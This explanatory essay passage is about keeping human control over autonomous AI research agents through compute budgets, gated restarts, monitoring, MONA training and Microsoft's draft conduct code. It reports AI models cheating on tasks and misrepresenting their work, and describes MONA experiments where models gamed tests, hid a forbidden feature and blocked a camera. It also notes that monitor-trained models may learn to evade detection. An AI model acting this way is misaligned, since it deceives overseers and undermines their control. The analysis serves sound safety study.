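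Some of the cheating may not be deliberate. UK AISI found that models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and suggests that some may have misunderstood the rules. *Why do models task game* reports that models which misrepresent their work often show no plan to deceive in their reasoning, so the behavior could come from a simple habit. This weakens the case that such agents have hidden aims. It offers less reassurance that they will stay within limits on compute, because an agent that misunderstands a limit can exceed it as easily as one that ignores it.

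Better models don't necessarily cheat more, either. GPT-6.2 Astra was among the most capable models available when Gray Swan tested it, and it had the lowest cheating rate. If developers can keep lowering these rates, a larger or longer run won't necessarily be more dangerous. But the tests used short tasks with rules written in advance, and a program that runs for months would meet many situations that its rules don't cover.

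## Can people keep control by holding the outer loop and the compute budget?

A laboratory that is unsure how a model would behave in the sixth month of a research program can split the work into shorter runs, much like Drexler's bounded services, and have people make the decisions in between. People already made the largest of those decisions in the efforts that companies gave detailed accounts of. Quanta Magazine describes OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team as autonomous agents working under the direction of mathematicians. Both parts are fair, since agents ran the inner loop and people ran the outer one.

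### Six decisions to keep

The table lists the decisions a person can hold, the condition of the catastrophe that each removes, and the price in speed.

| Decision | Condition it removes | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Which problem to attack | A persistent goal, in part: the system doesn't choose what to pursue next | Small, though people may overlook a better problem |
| Which tools and networks to permit | Access to the outside world, and the riskiest part of the freedom to choose means | Agents can't look up new papers or use outside services |
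| How much compute to allow | The practical effect of a goal with no resource limit | Some runs end shortly before they would have succeeded |
| Whether to continue | A persistent goal, in practice: work stops unless a person renews it | Machines wait while people decide |
| What carries over between runs | The stored plans that a persistent goal would need | The next run repeats some lost work |
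| Whether to accept the result | The endless usefulness of compute once a proof exists | Time for formal checking and expert review |

Decisions about the outer loop and the compute budget restrict what a system can do, but they don't change its goal. If the goal is unlimited, a fixed budget doesn't make it limited.

The decisions also depend on one another. A compute budget needs to be combined with a restriction on network access, because an agent can do a lot of damage with a few tokens. If network access is restricted but there is no budget, a hopeless search could occupy the laboratory's own machines indefinitely.

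People can safely leave one large choice to the system, which is the mathematics, and none of the six decisions takes that away.

Human decisions don't always slow the work. If a fixed rule had kept every OpenAI team on its original problem after the Euler proof, Navier–Stokes would probably have taken longer.

### A project in 24-hour runs

Take a project the size of the Navier–Stokes effort and put it under four rules:

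1. Each run lasts at most 24 hours and has a fixed token limit. The software that serves the model counts the tokens and stops answering when the limit is reached, whatever the agents are doing.
2. The agents can run code, use Lean and search a stored library, but they have no connection to the internet.
3. At the end of a run, a separate program passes everything the agents have submitted to Lean. The next run receives the lemmas that Lean accepts, along with the definitions they use. Messages, notes and unfinished arguments go to an archive that auditors can read and agents can't.
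4. Nothing restarts until a person has looked at the new lemmas and decided to continue. If nobody decides, the project stays stopped.

Much of mathematics fits within these rules. An average result in OpenAI's October release took about three hours of compute, and the two subagents behind the August zeta bound worked for about seven hours between them. Ten thousand agents could still plan together for a whole day and divide the work as they liked. A one-day limit would not stop harm that takes only minutes, so the closed network has to protect against it.

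Only the third rule is unusual. A Lean lemma records that something is true but contains no instruction to pursue it. The second day's agents therefore start with better mathematics than the first day's agents did, but without the first day's plans. They also don't inherit a record of accepted cheats, which Vaid's experiments suggest strongly influences how agents behave.

But the third rule also discards useful work. The zeta bound began with a subagent's failed construction and numerical evidence about where it failed, neither of which was a lemma. Under the rule, the coordinator could have used them that day, but not the next unless a person had understood their importance and put them into the new prompt. Sumner, who isn't a mathematician, probably couldn't have done so. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem would have lost their tree of unproved statements, which served as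 their plan. A looser rule could let a person approve a short list of open statements for the next run, but that person would need to know the subject.

#### How much slower would it be?

The token limit has to come first, because it determines how large a team the project can support. OpenAI used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes in 88 hours, an average of about 35 billion a day. At the public price Willison used to estimate the effort's cost, that is nearly $1.8 million a day.

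But use on the busiest day can be far above the average. If the agents used nearly all of those tokens in the last 38 hours, after the Euler result, they used about 82 billion a day, and a limit of 35 billion would have ended each run after about ten hours. A laboratory could set the limit at 82 billion, but that would do little to restrain the project on quieter days.

Suppose the limit is high enough and the proof still takes 88 hours of search. If the agents spend the last six hours of each run putting their results into Lean, 18 hours remain for search, so the project needs five runs and four human decisions. If they also lose six hours after each restart rebuilding informal ideas, it needs seven runs and six decisions. The total time then depends mostly on how quickly people decide.

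| Time for each human decision | Nothing lost at a restart | Six hours lost at each restart |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5.3 days | 7.5 days |
| 12 hours | 7 days | 10 days |
| 2 days | 13 days | 19 days |

OpenAI's actual effort took about 4.4 days, including 17 hours for the Lean version. The Euler result alone would have spanned three runs. The six-hour figures are guesses, and the loss could be much larger if the proof needed a forgotten idea.

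Even a 19-day delay would do almost no harm to mathematics, since the question had been open for roughly 90 years, but it could badly hurt a company that wants to be first.

### When approval is empty

A person can control whether an agent restarts without contributing anything to the decision. Sumner came close to this in August because he had no way to judge the mathematics. Anthropic describes his messages to Claude as mostly variants of "keep going".

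Approval is informative only if the person would sometimes refuse. If a reviewer approves 99 percent of harmless restarts and 95 percent of harmful ones, an approval lowers the odds that a restart is harmful by only about 4 percent. If the reviewer approved only 20 percent of the harmful ones, an approval would cut those odds to about a fifth of their previous value.

Part of the answer is to set limits that don't depend on the reviewer's attention. A budget that expires by default works even when nobody is thinking about it, and a closed network stays closed even if someone approves the next run carelessly. Reviewers can also judge progress better from checked outputs than from the system's own account. Even someone who can't follow a proof can see whether Lean accepted any new lemmas yesterday.

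However, basing the decision on that number alone would be a mistake. In August, a rule against restarting after a session with no new lemma would have ended Claude's attempt after its first session, before the session in which it found the new bound. A better rule would allow a set number of unproductive runs and then require a specialist to give a reason for another. The specialist might still approve too readily, but the project couldn't continue for months just because nobody objected.

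### When there is too much to read

OpenAI's agents sent 4.9 million messages across all the problems they attempted. At ten seconds a message, one person would need almost seven working years to read them. To keep up during an 88-hour effort, a laboratory would need about 155 people reading around the clock. The messages were only part of the output, which totaled about 300 billion tokens.

Reading a random sample is a weak substitute. A sample of 1,000 messages would almost certainly reveal a problem that affects one message in 100, but it has only about a 1 percent chance of including any message with a problem that affects one in 100,000.

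Automated monitoring can cover every message. Suppose a model reads all 4.9 million and flags one in a thousand. At a minute each, people could read the 4,900 flagged messages in about 80 hours, which is two weeks' work for one person or a day's work for ten. If 50 of the 4.9 million messages mattered and the monitor caught 90 percent of them, people would see 45 and miss five. Isolation has to keep the agents that sent those five from reaching anything important.

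OpenAI says it used the same "monitoring and isolation" throughout as in its other evaluations of advanced models. It doesn't say what the monitors looked for, how many messages they flagged or how long people took to respond, so outsiders can't tell how closely its monitoring matched the arithmetic above. Monitoring can also have gaps, as Anthropic's incomplete first scan for cybersecurity incidents shows.

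Lean also helps people manage the volume of messages. Because it checks the proof, a laboratory doesn't need to read the messages to judge the theorem and can use its limited human attention to examine how the agents behaved.

### When a rival might be faster

The rumour that set off OpenAI's effort was misleading. When the Lean check was complete on September 6, the company still believed Alpöge and Buckmaster had a solution of Navier–Stokes, and it contacted them to offer a joint announcement. It learned only then that they had solved the Euler equations with a force. Fear of losing a race can therefore hurry a company even when its rival is working on a different result. The dispute over credit that followed, which Axios treats as a question of trust in AI companies' tools, shows how much priority still matters to the people involved.

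On the slowest schedule in the table, OpenAI would have finished around September 20. A company in that position would be tempted to let software restart the runs, and then to let a model decide which problems get more compute.

People can automate restarts without letting a model control them. They could authorize five consecutive runs at once, cap the total number of tokens, and have a fixed program start each run when the previous one ends. They would then make one decision a week instead of one a day. They could also read the lemmas from the first 18 hours of a run while the agents spend the last six on formalization, so that the next run starts without a pause. Both changes recover most of the lost time, but people would be deciding on older or less complete information.

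Technical safeguards can't do much more about this weakness. A hard limit is outside the model's control, but the people at the company who set it can raise it when a competitor seems close. Limits shared by several companies would reduce the pressure to do so. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that steerable and accountable systems "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress". That statement is welcome, but it doesn't commit the company to any particular limit.

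### When an agent manages the compute

A person can't assign tokens to 10,000 agents, so a lead agent may decide how many helpers, if any, each subproblem gets. That agent then controls part of the outer loop, even if a person chose the problem and set the total compute budget.

Software can keep the total fixed at every level. Let B be the lead agent's budget and u the amount it has already used. If it gives budgets b₁ to bₖ to k helpers, the software that transfers the tokens allows it only when

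b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ ≤ B − u

and subtracts each transfer from the lead agent's own account. A helper that launches further helpers has to pay for them out of its share. However many levels the team has, all the agents together can't use more than B. The arrangement resembles a prepaid card, whereas an agent with access to the laboratory's cloud account would be holding something closer to a credit card with no clear limit. Permissions can work the same way, with no helper receiving access that the lead agent lacks.

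A lead agent can still waste compute on a bad idea within its compute budget, and the result is a failed run. It can also ask for more compute, but a person has reason to be sceptical of such requests, given how badly the agents in the Fermat project estimated their remaining work. A request backed by newly proved lemmas deserves more weight than one backed by a forecast.

This reply works only while the lead agent allocates compute solely within a run. If the agent also decides when the next run starts and how large that run's budget is, people have given up two of the six decisions, and the system is much closer to directing its own research.

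### Training on the next step

All of these limits act on a model from outside. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a training method that reduces a model's incentive to make undesirable long-term plans. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the better-rewarded behavior more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by everything that follows it:

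r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ and r₃ are later rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action with no immediate reward can still score well if it leads to a large reward several steps later. A model can learn excellent strategies this way, but it can also learn to use an early step to make a later evaluation easier to pass.

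MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgment in their place:

r₁ + A

where A is the overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. In a search for a proof, a mathematician might rate how promising a proposed lemma looks, and training would use that rating whether or not the lemma later led to a theorem. The model can still work towards distant results, but only along routes that make sense to the overseer.

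The researchers tested this in three small settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA it earned less measured reward and wrote better code.
- A language model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although its summaries never mentioned it. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without that information.
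- In a simple grid game, an agent had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. With a long planning horizon it learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

In the loan test, changing only the stated nationality greatly reduced the ordinary model's performance but did not affect the MONA model's. This is good evidence that the hidden information was driving the ordinary model's decisions.

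In another experiment, which matters more for designing an outer loop, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with a forecast based on results. They had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scored its decision. The model went back to using nationality, which was forbidden. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible beforehand, not on how well it turned out.

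These tests were small. The two language tasks had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model by 2026. Programs and other models supplied the approval, so the experiments don't show how well tired or hurried people would do that job. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that MONA doesn't help when a single action is enough to cheat, that it leaves the model with an incentive to impress the overseer, and that it can't guarantee the model won't learn bad plans from another part of its training.

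It can also reduce performance. The researchers give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down. A deep proof can contain steps like that. For instance, before the unit distance proof, Tsimerman had regarded growing number systems as a frightening route that often fails, so he might have rated it poorly.

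But Move 37 was a good move because the rules of Go define winning exactly, and Lean defines success in a proof almost as exactly. So the case for MONA is weaker for the mathematics than for the decisions around it, such as how an agent manages files, helpers and compute. A laboratory could let a model learn from finished proofs in a sealed environment and rely on advance approval for how it uses resources. Nobody appears to have tested that combination.

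In early 2025, the researchers thought that systems at the time probably didn't need MONA, and they recommended more monitoring first. They also warned that if a laboratory trains a capable model against its monitor, the model may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behavior. This risk applies to every monitor in an outer loop. They advised designers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. By that standard, a step should be about the size of a single lemma or request for compute, far smaller than a day's work by 10,000 agents.

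### Microsoft's draft code

A model could also have its own rules about when to stop. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published as a draft on September 14, 2026, sets out such rules for the company's MAI models.

*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains the code's most relevant provision, which is that a model must fail its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. In mathematics, a model that can't find a proof within its limits should therefore report that it has failed, and should not look for extra machines or a flaw in the checker. It would have to value following the rules more than proving any theorem.

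Several other provisions match the decisions in an outer loop. Autonomous work needs an agreed stopping condition, and a model may not continue past it or restart without new authorization. Models should have only the access they need, must not hide their action traces from auditors, and must accept interruption and shutdown. Text from files, websites and other AI systems has no authority by default, so an agent would treat another agent's message as information, not as an order. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that models may not expand the goals their operators set, and that any helpers they use must obey shutdown and work under limits at least as strict as their own.

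Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, connected Microsoft's draft code of conduct to the OpenAI agents' July attack on Hugging Face, which he called "a warning shot". In BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), he also called for laboratories to coordinate to keep control of AI.

A hard limit such as a token counter works even on a model that has learned nothing about rules, but it restricts only the resource it counts. The draft's written rules can also apply to situations that no engineer foresaw, provided training has made the model follow them. In September Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training. It opened a six-week consultation and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. The company calls the code a "north star" and doesn't guarantee that its models follow it now.

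The document also covers only MAI models, while other companies' models produced the 2026 proofs. Hennis advises organizations to treat it as evidence of Microsoft's intentions, not as a control. He points out that some of its provisions are specific enough to test, including the stopping condition and the ban on hiding action traces. A laboratory could test the stopping condition on an unsolved problem by ending a run while the model still has a promising lemma to prove.
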